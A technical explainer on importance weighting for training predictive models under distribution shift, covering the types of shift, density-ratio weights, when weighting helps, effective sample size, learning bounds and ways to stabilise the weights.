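# Importance weighting for training under distribution shift

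## Training on one distribution, testing on another

Importance weighting is a technique in statistics and machine learning for training a predictive model on data whose distribution differs from that of the data the model will meet in use. It trains the model on weighted examples, giving more weight to kinds of examples that are more common in use than in the training set and less to kinds that are rarer. This mismatch, called distribution shift or dataset shift, is common, but most textbook methods assume it doesn't exist. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an email filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the types of spam may have changed. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mentions self-driving cars that learn in good weather and must also work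 in bad weather.

### Inputs, labels and risk

The setup is ordinary supervised learning. An example is a pair (x, y), where the input x might be the pixels of a photograph or the words of an email, and the label y is the correct answer for that input. The label is a number in regression and one of a fixed list of classes in classification. A predictor f is a function from inputs to guesses at the label. Training means picking f from a family of functions called the model class, such as all linear functions or all settings of a particular neural network.

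A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the prediction f(x) is for a single example with label y. Regression mostly uses the squared difference between prediction and label. For classification, the natural choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but this loss is hard to optimise because it jumps between 0 and 1. Practitioners therefore usually train on a smoother substitute, such as cross-entropy, and count errors for evaluation.

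A density p(x, y) describes how often pairs turn up: high where they are common, zero where they never occur. The training distribution has density p_tr and the test distribution, the one the predictor will face in use, has density p_te. Write E_te for the expectation under the test distribution, meaning the average over endlessly many pairs drawn from it, and E_tr likewise for the training distribution. The test risk of a predictor is its expected loss in use:

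R(f) = E_te[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

This is the quantity to make small, and nobody can compute it, because p_te is unknown. Unweighted training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, puts an average over the n training examples in its place,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

and minimises that over the model class, usually with some penalty on complicated predictors.

For a predictor f fixed before seeing the data, the loss on each training pair drawn from p_tr has expectation E_tr[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], and so does the average loss over n pairs. If p_tr = p_te, this expectation is the test risk R(f), so the training average is an unbiased estimate of it. The predictor that training selects will look somewhat better on the training set than it really is, because it was selected for its fit to that set. Under standard conditions, unweighted training is also consistent, meaning that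 the selected predictor approaches the best one in the model class as n grows.

That argument depends on the two distributions being equal. If they differ, the average still converges, but to the expected loss on the training distribution. Suppose a car's image classifier errs on 2% of clear-weather pictures and 20% of rainy ones, and 95% of the training pictures show clear weather. Its error on the training distribution is 2.9%. If half the driving takes place in rain, its error in use is 11%, and another million pictures from the same source would only make the 2.9% estimate more precise. Unweighted training can also choose the worse predictor. A second classifier that errs on 4% of clear pictures and 8% of rainy ones has a higher error on the training distribution, 4.2%, but a lower error in use, 6%, so unweighted training would favor the first.

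### What can change

There are two ways to split a joint density into factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y). In the first factorization, an input is drawn and then receives a label, with p(y | x) giving the probability of each label for that input. In the second, the label is drawn first, and p(x | y) gives the distribution of inputs in that class. In most named kinds of shift, one factor changes and the other stays fixed.

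| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | inputs | labels given inputs | |
| Label shift | proportions of labels | inputs within each label | class-prior shift, target shift, prior probability shift |
| Changed labelling | labels given inputs | inputs | concept shift, class-posterior shift; label noise or output noise if the cause is corrupted labels |
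| Class-conditional shift | inputs within each label | proportions of labels | conditional shift |
| Joint shift | anything | nothing assumed | full-distribution shift |

In the opening chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey illustrates covariate shift with a model that predicts lung cancer five years ahead from a person's recent smoking. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk that goes with a given amount of smoking. A predictor that had captured that relation exactly would need no correction. But a misspecified model, one whose class does not contain the true relation, cannot fit well everywhere, and where it fits best depends on where the training inputs lie.

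The standard example of label shift is a change in the share of spam in an inbox. Suppose the word "prize" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of other mail. In a training set that is half spam, a message with that word is spam with probability 0.95. In an inbox where a tenth of the mail is spam, the probability is 0.69, even though the word is just as common in each class. So p(y | x) changes under label shift. Similarly, p(y) usually changes under covariate shift. For example, a smoking ban should reduce the number of cancers even if the risk for smokers and for nonsmokers stays the same. A change in the proportions of labels therefore doesn't prove label shift.

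Causal direction often helps decide whether covariate shift or label shift is the better description. Smoking causes cancer, so when predicting cancer from smoking it is natural to hold p(y | x) fixed. Diseases cause symptoms, so when predicting a disease from its symptoms it is more natural to hold p(x | y) fixed. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of weather forecasting, where label shift makes no sense because today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain. A change in how often it rains therefore counts as covariate shift.

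Under changed labelling the same input calls for a different answer. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists medical causes, among them different standards of care and different intensity of follow-up, so that two patients with identical records can have different prospects at two hospitals. Label noise is the humbler version. A hurried annotator marks some cats as dogs, and the training set then contains corrupted labels ỹ in place of true ones, with

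p_tr(ỹ | x) = Σ_y p(ỹ | y, x) p_te(y | x)

where p(ỹ | y, x) is the probability that a true label y ends up recorded as ỹ. Lu and colleagues call this extremely harmful to unweighted training, because a network with enough parameters can fit even random labels and will learn the mistakes along with the rest.

Switching to a new camera is a simple case of class-conditional shift. The proportions of cats and dogs stay the same, but the pictures of each have different colours and brightness. This problem generally has no unique solution without labelled test data, and Lu and colleagues note that methods for it tend to assume that some transformation of the input makes each class look the same in training and test. Such a transformation may exist for cameras. Storkey describes matching the distributions of pixel brightness with gamma correction, a one-parameter adjustment of intensities. *TAFFY*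 (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, simulates a pure class-conditional shift by favouring rows near a random centre, with a different centre for each class, and normalising within each class separately. A single normaliser for the whole table would generally change the class proportions too.

Joint shift covers each of these shifts and any mixture of them. After several years, the share of spam in the email the spam filter receives may have changed, the spam may be written in a different style, and recipients may have changed their minds about which newsletters they want.

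Many shifts come from how people collect data. In another of Storkey's examples, a street survey tends to miss people with poor mobility. If the chance that a pair from the test population enters the training set depends on x alone, the result is covariate shift. If it depends on y alone, the result is label shift, as when an engineer discards examples of a common class to balance the training set. If it depends on both, neither simplification applies. The street survey may produce only covariate shift if it records mobility, but if it omits mobility, people's answers can still be linked to their chance of being surveyed.

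### What data each setting supplies

Labelled training data are available in every setting, usually in large quantities. The data available from the test distribution limit what a method can correct.

For covariate shift and label shift the usual supplement is a batch of unlabelled test inputs, as Sugiyama (2024), in *Importance-Weighting Approach to Distribution Shift Adaptation*, sets out. These would be emails from the new inbox with no marks to say which are spam. They carry information about p_te(x), which under covariate shift is the very factor that changed. Under label shift they help less directly. The test inputs then follow

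p_te(x) = Σ_y p_te(y) p_tr(x | y)

which is a mixture of classes that the training data already describe, in unknown proportions. One can solve for the proportions provided the class distributions are linearly independent, which for two classes just means that they differ.

Unlabelled test inputs are not enough to correct for joint shift, because two test distributions can have the same distribution of inputs but a different label for every input. Methods for joint shift therefore assume a small set of labelled pairs from p_te, which several papers call validation data. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that this set is far smaller than the training set and say that a method should beat training on the small set alone.

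Researchers disagree about whether it is reasonable to ask for such a sample. Sugiyama considers the requirement too strong and lists it among the field's open problems. Storkey argued in 2009 that only a foolhardy practitioner would use predictions without ever checking them in the test domain, so some labels must eventually become available, except for one-off predictions such as election results. That seems right for a spam filter, whose users complain within the day, but it is less reassuring when the label is a cancer diagnosis five years away.

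### Support and coverage

The support of a distribution is the set of points where its density is above zero. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a square divided into a two-by-two grid. The training distribution is uniform over the two cells on the left and the test distribution is uniform over all four, so the training support is the left half of the square and the test support is the whole square.

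Coverage means that the training support contains the test support, so p_te(x, y) > 0 implies p_tr(x, y) > 0. It fails in the picture because half of the test cases lie on the right, where there are no training data. If the two distributions were swapped, coverage would hold, and some training data would lie outside the test support. Supports can also match exactly or overlap in part. Weighting needs coverage because the weight has the training density in its denominator and because reweighting cannot add examples that the training set lacks.

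The coverage requirement depends on the type of shift. Under covariate shift, every kind of input that occurs in use must be possible in training. Under label shift, every class that occurs in use must occur in training. Failures can be easy to overlook because a class may be present while some of its subclasses are missing, as when a training set for "dog" contains no terriers. Coverage is a yes-or-no condition, so a region that supplies one training example in a million satisfies it, though so few examples may be of very little use in practice.

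### Where the idea came from

The arithmetic of importance weighting is older than machine learning. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, connect it to importance sampling, which estimates an average over a distribution that is hard to sample from by drawing from an easier one and multiplying each value by the ratio of the two densities. For importance sampling they cite a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris on the transmission of particles; *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling* (2022) also lists reports that Kahn wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1949. Survey statisticians use a closely related estimator, proposed by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952, which divides each respondent's answer by the probability that the survey would select that person. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, suggest reading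 the resulting weight as the number of people in the population whom the respondent represents. Hidetoshi Shimodaira drew on both traditions in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which gave covariate shift its name. Shimodaira later wrote that the weighting was not the paper's main contribution, since statisticians had long known that the way of sampling alters the distribution of a sample; the paper focused on a criterion for choosing the weights. These comments appeared in the 2009 volume that grew out of a workshop at the 2006 NIPS machine learning conference and collected work on the subject from statistics and machine learning. Reweighting by the density ratio is still a common response to covariate shift, according to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), which adds that it can be unstable in finite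 samples.

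## The importance weight and what it requires

The test risk is an average over a distribution that has supplied few labelled examples or none. Importance weighting turns it into an average over the training distribution, by multiplying and dividing by the training density inside the integral:

R(f) = ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p_te(x, y) dx dy

R(f) = ∫ [p_te(x, y) / p_tr(x, y)] ℓ(f(x), y) p_tr(x, y) dx dy

R(f) = E_tr[ w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) ]

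The ratio w(x, y) = p_te(x, y) / p_tr(x, y) is the importance weight, or density ratio. A kind of example three times as common in use as in training has weight 3, and one half as common has weight 0.5. The weights average 1 over the training distribution.

Weighted training puts the n training examples in place of the expectation and minimises

R̂_w(f) = (1/n) Σ w(x_i, y_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

For a predictor fixed in advance, this is an unbiased estimate of the test risk, just as the plain average is when the two distributions agree. Lu and colleagues note that its minimiser is also consistent. Under covariate shift, both densities contain the same factor p(y | x), which cancels and leaves w(x) = p_te(x) / p_tr(x). Under label shift, p(x | y) cancels and leaves w(y) = p_te(y) / p_tr(y).

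The identity is useful for evaluation as well as training. The car's classifier errs on 2% of clear pictures and 20% of rainy ones, and clear pictures make up 95% of the training data but 50% of those seen in use. The weights are therefore 0.526 for clear pictures and 10 for rainy ones, and the weighted error on the training distribution is 0.95 × 0.526 × 2% + 0.05 × 10 × 20% = 11%, which is the error in use. Kimura and Hino describe a form of cross-validation based on this identity, which trains on all but one example and multiplies the loss on the held-out example by its weight. They also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates were consistently below the true test risk, even though the estimator is unbiased in theory.

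### Three premises

The algebra needs coverage, because the training expectation simply omits the loss on test cases where p_tr is zero.

It also needs the true weights. Occasionally someone knows them. If the chance of entering the training set depends on x alone, the weight is P(selected) / P(selected | x), so a survey designer who knows that people with poor mobility are half as likely as average to take part can give each of them a weight of 2. Usually the weights are estimates. Training with some other non-negative weights v(x) that average 1 still minimises a risk, but it is the risk under an input distribution with density v(x) p_tr(x), which may be nobody's test distribution. Unweighted training is the case v = 1. (An error that multiplies every weight by the same constant is harmless to the choice of predictor, at least when there is no penalty term, because it rescales the whole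 objective.)

When the weight depends on x alone, there is a further premise, that p(y | x) is the same in training and test. If it isn't, the weighted expectation equals

∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p_te(x) p_tr(y | x) dx dy

which combines the new inputs with the old labels. Suppose the users of a spam filter have gone off newsletters that they used to want. Weights based on the text of the emails would give newsletters their correct share of the objective, and the filter would still learn that people want them. Unlabelled test inputs cannot expose the problem.

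### Why a poor model needs weights

Even when all three premises hold, weighting may be unnecessary. A small example shows why. Let x be 0 or 1, with y = 0 when x = 0 and y = 10 when x = 1. The probability that x = 1 is 0.1 in training and 0.5 in testing, so the weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 at x = 1 and 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 at x = 0. The model class contains only constants, so the model must predict the same number c for both inputs. With squared error, the best c is the average label under whichever distribution the objective represents.

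| Weight at x = 0 | Weight at x = 1 | Best constant | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 41 |
| 0.778 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 29 |
| 0.556 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Unweighted training gives c = 1, which is nearly right for 90% of training examples but badly wrong for half of the test cases. The correct weights give c = 5. The middle row shows the result for an engineer who wrongly believes that x = 1 in 30% of test cases. All of these constants are calculated for an infinite training set, so more data would not change them.

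If the model's value at each x can be set independently, the unweighted objective 0.9 f(0)² + 0.1 (10 − f(1))² is minimized at f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 10. Replacing 0.9 and 0.1 with any other positive weights gives the same two values, so the model gets both points right with or without the correction.

The same reasoning works for any covariate shift. Write m(x) for the mean of y given x. The expected squared error on the test distribution is E_te[ (f(x) − m(x))² ] plus a noise term that no predictor can reduce. If the class contains m, choosing f = m makes the first term zero under every input distribution. If the class doesn't contain m, every candidate differs from m somewhere, and the input density determines how much each error counts. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives the corresponding argument for models that predict a whole distribution of labels with loss −log p_θ(y | x). At each x, the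 expected loss of any other parameter exceeds that of the true parameter by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted distributions. This measure of difference is never negative, so the true parameter has the lowest risk under both the training and test inputs.

The results so far assume unlimited data. With little data, covariate shift can harm even a well-specified model. In a training set of 20 examples from the two-point problem, there is a 12% chance that x = 1 never occurs, which leaves the model no data for estimating f(1). With n training examples and label noise of variance σ², the estimate of f(1) averages about n/10 labels, so its variance is roughly 10σ²/n. Averaged over the test distribution, the excess error is about 5.6σ²/n, compared with 2σ²/n if the training inputs had been evenly split. Importance weighting doesn't reduce this error, because all the examples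 at x = 1 have the same weight and their average doesn't change.

With a penalty on large values, a class that contains the truth can behave like one that doesn't, because the penalty has the most effect where training data are scarce. If we add 0.1 (f(0)² + f(1)²) to the noiseless objective, unweighted training gives f(1) = 5, while weighted training gives 8.3. Besides weighting, another remedy is to use a smaller penalty. With 0.01 in place of 0.1, unweighted training gives f(1) = 9.1.

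### Shimodaira's result and the case against weights

The classical theory concerns maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This amounts to training with the loss −log p_θ(y | x). In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira considered weighted versions with a general weight function. If the model is misspecified, the density ratio is asymptotically the optimal weight. With this weight, the estimate converges to the parameter with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, averaged over test inputs. Weighted training is therefore consistent in the sense that it finds the best member of the model class, though that member may still be poor. Ordinary maximum likelihood converges instead to the best parameter for the training inputs. If the model is correctly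 specified, uniform weights are asymptotically optimal.

At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between these extremes. The two-point problem shows why if its labels now have noise of variance σ² and their mean differs by only Δ between x = 0 and x = 1. A constant fitted without weights ends up 0.4Δ away from the best constant for the test distribution, which adds 0.16Δ² to the test error. Weighting removes this error but multiplies the variance of the estimate, σ²/n, by about 2.8, so it lowers the total error only when n exceeds roughly 11σ²/Δ². This threshold is about 1,100 examples if Δ is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and if Δ is zero, weighting never helps.

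*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (by Zhang, Xie and Zhang) studies linear models fitted by least squares, with each example weighted by the density ratio raised to a power between 0 and 1. If the model is correctly specified, the fit converges to the same limit for every power, and the unweighted fit has the lowest expected test error of all these fits and their averages. The proof assumes the noise has the same variance at every x. If some inputs have noisier labels than others, there is a reason to weight examples that is unrelated to the test distribution.

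*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) compared two recognised routes to robustness, reweighting the training data and using a well-specified model. It noted that the variance of the weights limits reweighting unless the training and test distributions are close. A well-specified model needs no weights but is hard to obtain, though the paper suggested that very expressive model families might help. Both routes rely on the covariate shift assumption, which the paper called very strong and untestable, and therefore a possible source of silent failures.

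Shimodaira's comparison left room for doubt about the second route. It covered only weighted likelihood estimators, and only in the limit of large samples, so some cleverer use of the test inputs might still have beaten plain maximum likelihood. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, closed most of that gap. They proved that, with high probability and up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the excess test risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most

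Tr(I_te I_tr⁻¹) / n

Here I_tr and I_te are the Fisher information matrices under the training and test input distributions. I_tr describes how precisely the training inputs determine each parameter, and I_te describes how much an error in each parameter matters when the model is used. For the two-point model with unit noise, the matrices are diagonal, with entries (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) respectively, and the trace is 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.6, the same factor as before.

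They also proved a matching lower bound, which means that no algorithm, even one that knows both input densities exactly, can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for every true parameter in a small neighbourhood. If a linear regression has d inputs that are standard normal in training, and normal with mean α and variance s² per coordinate in testing, the trace is ‖α‖² + s²d. With ten inputs and s = 1, moving the test mean by 3 raises the trace from 10 to 19, so the model needs about twice the data.

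The theorem does not require the density ratio to have an upper bound, or even to exist. In the paper's logistic regression example, the training inputs lie on a sphere and the test inputs on a shifted copy of it. The two spheres overlap in at most a thin ring, so coverage fails almost everywhere and the importance weights do not exist. Maximum likelihood still works because the same model formula holds on both spheres. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the model is correct, which cannot be checked on the second sphere using the training data.

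The remaining, more technical assumptions are that the loss is smooth, with a bounded third derivative and a single minimum, that the Fisher information is invertible, and that n exceeds a threshold, which can be large. In the linear regression example, the threshold reaches order d³ when the mean shift is large.

Ge and colleagues also show that weights can help for some misspecified models, where unweighted maximum likelihood is inconsistent and the weighted version is consistent. They give a finite-sample bound for weighted maximum likelihood, which needs an upper limit on the weights, and construct a case in which no method does better. The second result is much narrower than its counterpart for well-specified models, since it holds for specially chosen distributions and model classes. They treat the well-specified case as the practical one because, they argue, modern models are so expressive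 that they nearly contain the truth. But by the calculation with Δ above, even a small misspecification starts to matter once the training set is large enough.

### Kernel regression

Kernel ridge regression is a natural test of the expressiveness argument because its model class is too rich to describe with a fixed list of parameters. It predicts with f(x) = Σ c_i K(x_i, x), where the kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs, and it minimises the average squared error plus λ‖f‖². The norm ‖f‖ is large for functions that vary sharply, and the model class consists of the functions with a finite norm.

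Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that m belongs to this class and that no weight exceeds a bound B. They prove that the unweighted method then has the best possible worst-case rate, up to a logarithmic factor. For a kernel equivalent to D fixed features, the squared test error is of the order σ²BD log n / n. For richer kernels, whose eigenvalues (a measure of how much each successive feature contributes) fall off as j^(−2α), it is of the order

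(σ² B log n / n)^(2α/(2α+1))

In both cases B divides the sample size, so a largest weight of 10 can do as much harm as losing nine tenths of the training data, and no reweighting can undo that loss. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 result by Gizewski and colleagues that the weighted method also achieves the optimal rate in this setting when the weights are known and bounded.

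The guarantee for unweighted training depends on the penalty λ. For the richer kernels, λ must shrink in proportion to B^(−1/(2α+1)) as the bound B on the weights grows. With α = 1, a bound of 8 requires half the penalty that would suit a problem without shift. The choice of λ therefore depends on the size of the largest weight, even though training doesn't use the individual weights. Ordinary cross-validation tunes λ for the training distribution, so it tends to smooth too much.

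Ma and colleagues show that replacing the penalty with a hard limit on ‖f‖ can fail badly under covariate shift. They set the limit to the norm of the true function, which is the tightest limit that still admits the truth. This method is optimal without shift, but under covariate shift its error on some problems is at least of the order B³/n². If B grows like n^(2/3), that error never vanishes, while the error of the penalised version falls like n^(−2/9). In their simulations, the penalised predictor had a norm well above that of the true function, and the gap widened as B grew. The larger norm seems to be necessary to fit the regions where training data are scarce.

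Ma and colleagues use weights when the ratio has no upper bound but its average square under the training distribution is finite. This happens, for example, when the test inputs are standard normal and the training inputs are normal with variance 0.9, because the ratio then goes to infinity in the tails. They weight each example by the ratio, cut off at a level that rises with n, and prove that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors, assuming the true ratio is known and the kernel has bounded eigenfunctions. Their argument for unweighted training no longer applies in this setting, but they do not prove that unweighted training fails. Even so, the claim that a well-specified model never benefits from weights is too strong.

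### When each side is right

The two bodies of theory mostly disagree because they assume different things about the model. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, point out that the work favouring weights dealt with misspecified parametric models, while most of the work against them dealt with rich models that contained the true function. They analysed the missing combination, a rich model that does not contain the true function, using kernel ridge regression with an arbitrary weight function v.

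Their bound on the test error has two parts. The first is an estimation error that shrinks as n grows. The second, which does not shrink, is the distance between the class's best approximation to m under the test inputs and its best approximation under the input distribution that v implies. In the table above, the best constant for the test distribution is 5. Unweighted training gives a constant 4 away from it, which adds 4² = 16 to the test error, and the engineer's wrong weights give a constant 2 away, which adds 4. When the class contains m, the two approximations coincide, so the distance is zero and it is sensible to choose the weights that give the most stable estimate, which may well be uniform.

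So a class can be rich and still need weights. A class of smooth functions, for example, is misspecified if the truth has a jump. However, the result assumes that a best approximation exists inside the class. Gogolashvili and colleagues note that the persistent part also disappears if the class can approximate every function as closely as one likes, and some popular kernels have this property. For those kernels, only the finite-data problem of the penalty remains, and the practical question is how far the predictor still is from m in the regions that matter in use. Networks large enough to fit every training example raise a separate difficulty, because such a fit can make the weights irrelevant even if the model is wrong elsewhere.

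Importance weights are worth the variance they add when the model clearly cannot fit well everywhere, its errors are large compared with the noise, and the weights are moderate and accurately known. Unweighted training is better when there is good reason to believe the model's form is correct, or when the model class is flexible and the regularization penalty is light enough to allow a good fit in regions with little training data. Training residuals give some indication of which case applies, but they are least informative at inputs that are rare in the training data, where the choice matters most.

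None of the arguments for leaving weights out applies to label shift, because label shift changes the best prediction at a given x. Without weights, a more flexible model only learns the wrong answer more exactly. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) proves for kernel regression that the bias from incorrect weights persists however expressive the function class is. In the spam example, a perfect unweighted model still gives a message containing "prize" the training set's 0.95 probability of being spam. Weights of 0.2 for spam and 1.8 for other mail bring the prediction to 0.69, the correct value for the new inbox.

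## The variance of weighted training

With exact weights, the weighted loss of a fixed predictor is correct on average over many possible training sets, but a few examples can dominate the loss in any one of them. Suppose the training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the test inputs are normal with mean 2 and the same variance. The weight is then w(x) = exp(2x − 2), and half of the training examples have weights below 0.14. A training set of 1,000 examples typically has one or two above x = 3. Their weights are about 55 or more, because 16% of test cases lie in that region, so noise in their labels can change the whole fit. About a quarter of training sets of this size have no examples above 3.

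### Effective sample size

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, derive the variance of the weighted estimate for a fixed predictor:

Var[ R̂_w(f) ] = (1/n) ( E_te[ w ℓ² ] − R(f)² )

Here ℓ is short for ℓ(f(x), y). A plain average over n labelled test examples would have variance (1/n)(E_te[ℓ²] − R(f)²), so the only difference is the factor w. If the squared loss is unrelated to the weight, E_te[w ℓ²] equals E_te[w] times E_te[ℓ²], and E_te[w] is the same number as E_tr[w²]. This leads to the usual definition of the effective sample size,

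n_eff = n / E_tr[ w² ]

which is roughly the number of labelled test examples that would give an equally precise estimate. If half of the training examples have weight 2 and the rest have weight 0, the mean squared weight is 2 and n_eff is n/2, as one would expect after throwing half the data away. In the two-point problem the mean squared weight is 2.8, the same factor by which weighting multiplied the variance of the fitted constant.

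This definition of effective sample size can be too optimistic because it leaves out the loss. For the car's image classifier, the mean squared weight is 5.3, so the definition gives 1,000 pictures an effective sample size of about 190. But most of the classifier's errors occur in the rain, where the weights are large. The full variance formula gives an effective sample size of only about 99 for estimating the classifier's error rate.

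For unit-variance normal distributions whose means differ by d, the weight is exp(dx − d²/2) and the mean squared weight is exp(d²). A training set of 1,000 examples therefore has an effective sample size of about 368 at d = 1, 18 at d = 2 and 0.1 at d = 3. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) uses d = 0.05 to show that the largest possible weight is a poor guide to effective sample size. The weight still grows without limit as x increases, but the huge values occur where neither distribution has appreciable probability, and the effective sample size is 998.

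With several independent inputs, the exponents add. A shift of 0.5 in each of 20 inputs gives a mean squared weight of exp(20 × 0.25) = 148, which reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 examples to about 7. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove more generally that adding an input can never raise the effective sample size. In their simulation, the label depended only on the first input, and they trained decision trees on a million examples with the true weights. The test error still grew as they added irrelevant inputs whose means had shifted.

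An obvious remedy is to drop inputs before computing weights. Maia Polo and Vicente tried this on ten regression data sets, most of them padded with noise inputs. They created shifts that left an effective sample size below 1% of the training set. Trees with selected inputs and estimated weights generally did better than trees with all the inputs, often by a wide margin even when the latter had the true weights. However, they did not test trees with selected inputs and no weights, so some of the gain may come from the selection. Dropping an input can also discard useful information or break the covariate shift assumption, as with the street survey that fails to record mobility.

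The spread of the two distributions matters as well as the distance between them. If the training inputs have variance t² and the test inputs variance s², the mean squared weight is

E_tr[ w² ] = t² / (s √(2t² − s²)) · exp( (μ_te − μ_tr)² / (2t² − s²) )

For training inputs from N(1, 0.5²) and test inputs from N(2, 0.25²), the mean squared weight is 1.51 × 9.83, or about 14.9, so 150 training examples give an effective sample size of about 10. It is this small even though the largest possible weight is only about 29, because half of the test cases lie above x = 2 and only three or four of the 150 training examples do.

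The formula requires 2t² > s². If the training standard deviation is less than about 0.71 times the test standard deviation, the mean squared weight is infinite, even though coverage holds. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, tested both sides of this limit on a two-dimensional classification problem with known weights. The error fell fairly quickly as the training set grew when the ratio of training to test standard deviation was 0.75, but it was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples when the ratio was 0.3. They also worked through a case with equal means, a training standard deviation of 1 and a test standard deviation of 10. The largest weight in a sample then grows roughly as n^0.99, so collecting more data barely reduces its influence.

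In practice, people estimate the effective sample size from the observed weights as (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i². This estimate converges to the right value when the mean squared weight is finite, but it can never fall below 1, and it will be too high if the sample happens to contain no examples with large weights. At d = 3, the true value for 1,000 examples is 0.1, which is below any possible estimate. A low estimate is therefore a reliable warning, but a high one is weaker evidence that the variance is acceptable.

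### Learning bounds

Cortes and colleagues gave guarantees for known weights and losses between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds M, a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities implies that, for a fixed predictor and with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(f) − R̂_w(f)| ≤ M √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

A sharper bound also uses the variance of the weights:

R(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 E_tr[w²] log(1/δ) / n )

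In the second bound, the largest weight appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n, and the term that shrinks more slowly depends on the second moment. With the second pair of normal distributions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the first bound allows an error of 0.39 and the second allows 0.10. Adding log N to log(1/δ) extends the second bound to cover a choice among N predictors.

For most continuous distributions there is no finite M. Cortes and colleagues showed that a finite second moment is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

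R(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2^(5/4) √(E_tr[w²]) · [ (p log(2en/p) + log(4/δ)) / n ]^(3/8)

where p is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. The price is a slower rate. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the last term takes about 6.3 times as much data, compared with 4 times for a term that shrinks as 1/√n.

This guarantee limits only how far the weighted loss can fall below the true risk. Overestimates are harder to control because a single very large weight can produce one. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) note that heavy-tailed weights allow only polynomial bounds, such as Chebyshev's inequality, under which the chance of a large error falls much more slowly than exponentially.

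Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound for bounded weights. If the class contains a predictor that is always wrong, then with some fixed positive probability the weighted loss of at least one predictor is off by at least √((E_tr[w²] − 1) / (4n)). The second moment is thus not an artefact of the proof. But the always-wrong predictor is a rather special case, because its weighted loss is the average weight in the sample. Dividing all the weights by their average would remove its error completely without changing which predictor has the lowest weighted loss.

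### Flattened, relative and clipped weights

There are three common ways to weaken weights that are too variable, each at the cost of training for a somewhat different input distribution.

Flattened weights are w^γ, with γ between 0 (unweighted training) and 1 (full weighting). If the training and test inputs are normally distributed with unit variance and means 0 and d, training with w^γ amounts to training for test inputs with mean γd instead of d. The mean squared weight, after rescaling the weights to average 1, falls from exp(d²) to exp(γ²d²). At d = 2, using γ = 1/2 raises the effective sample size of 1,000 examples from 18 to 368, but it trains the model for inputs centred on 1 instead of 2. Flattened weights can still be arbitrarily large, though their second moment is always finite for γ ≤ 1/2.

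Relative weights, which Yamada and colleagues proposed in 2013, replace the training density in the denominator with a mixture of both densities:

w_η(x) = p_te(x) / (η p_te(x) + (1 − η) p_tr(x)) = w / (ηw + 1 − η)

Setting η = 0 gives the exact weight, and η = 1 gives uniform weights. For any η above 0, the weight cannot exceed 1/η. When w is small, w_η is close to w/(1 − η), so the correction is nearly intact, but w_η levels off when w is very large. Lu and colleagues point out that relative weights also have an advantage when the density ratio is unknown, because one can fit w_η directly by least squares, whereas raising a poor estimate of w to a power may not give a good estimate of w^γ.

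Clipping replaces each weight w with min(w, θ) for some ceiling θ. For losses between 0 and 1, this lowers the expected weighted loss by at most E_tr[max(w − θ, 0)].

The table compares these methods for 150 training inputs from N(1, 0.5²) and test inputs from N(2, 0.25²). The last column gives the mean of the input distribution that each method effectively trains the model for.

| Weights | 0.1 becomes | 29 becomes | Effective sample size | Mean input |
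|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.1 | 29 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Clipped at 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 15 | 1.92 |
| Relative, η = 0.1 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 17 | 1.89 |
| Flattened, γ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 5.4 | 24 | 1.80 |
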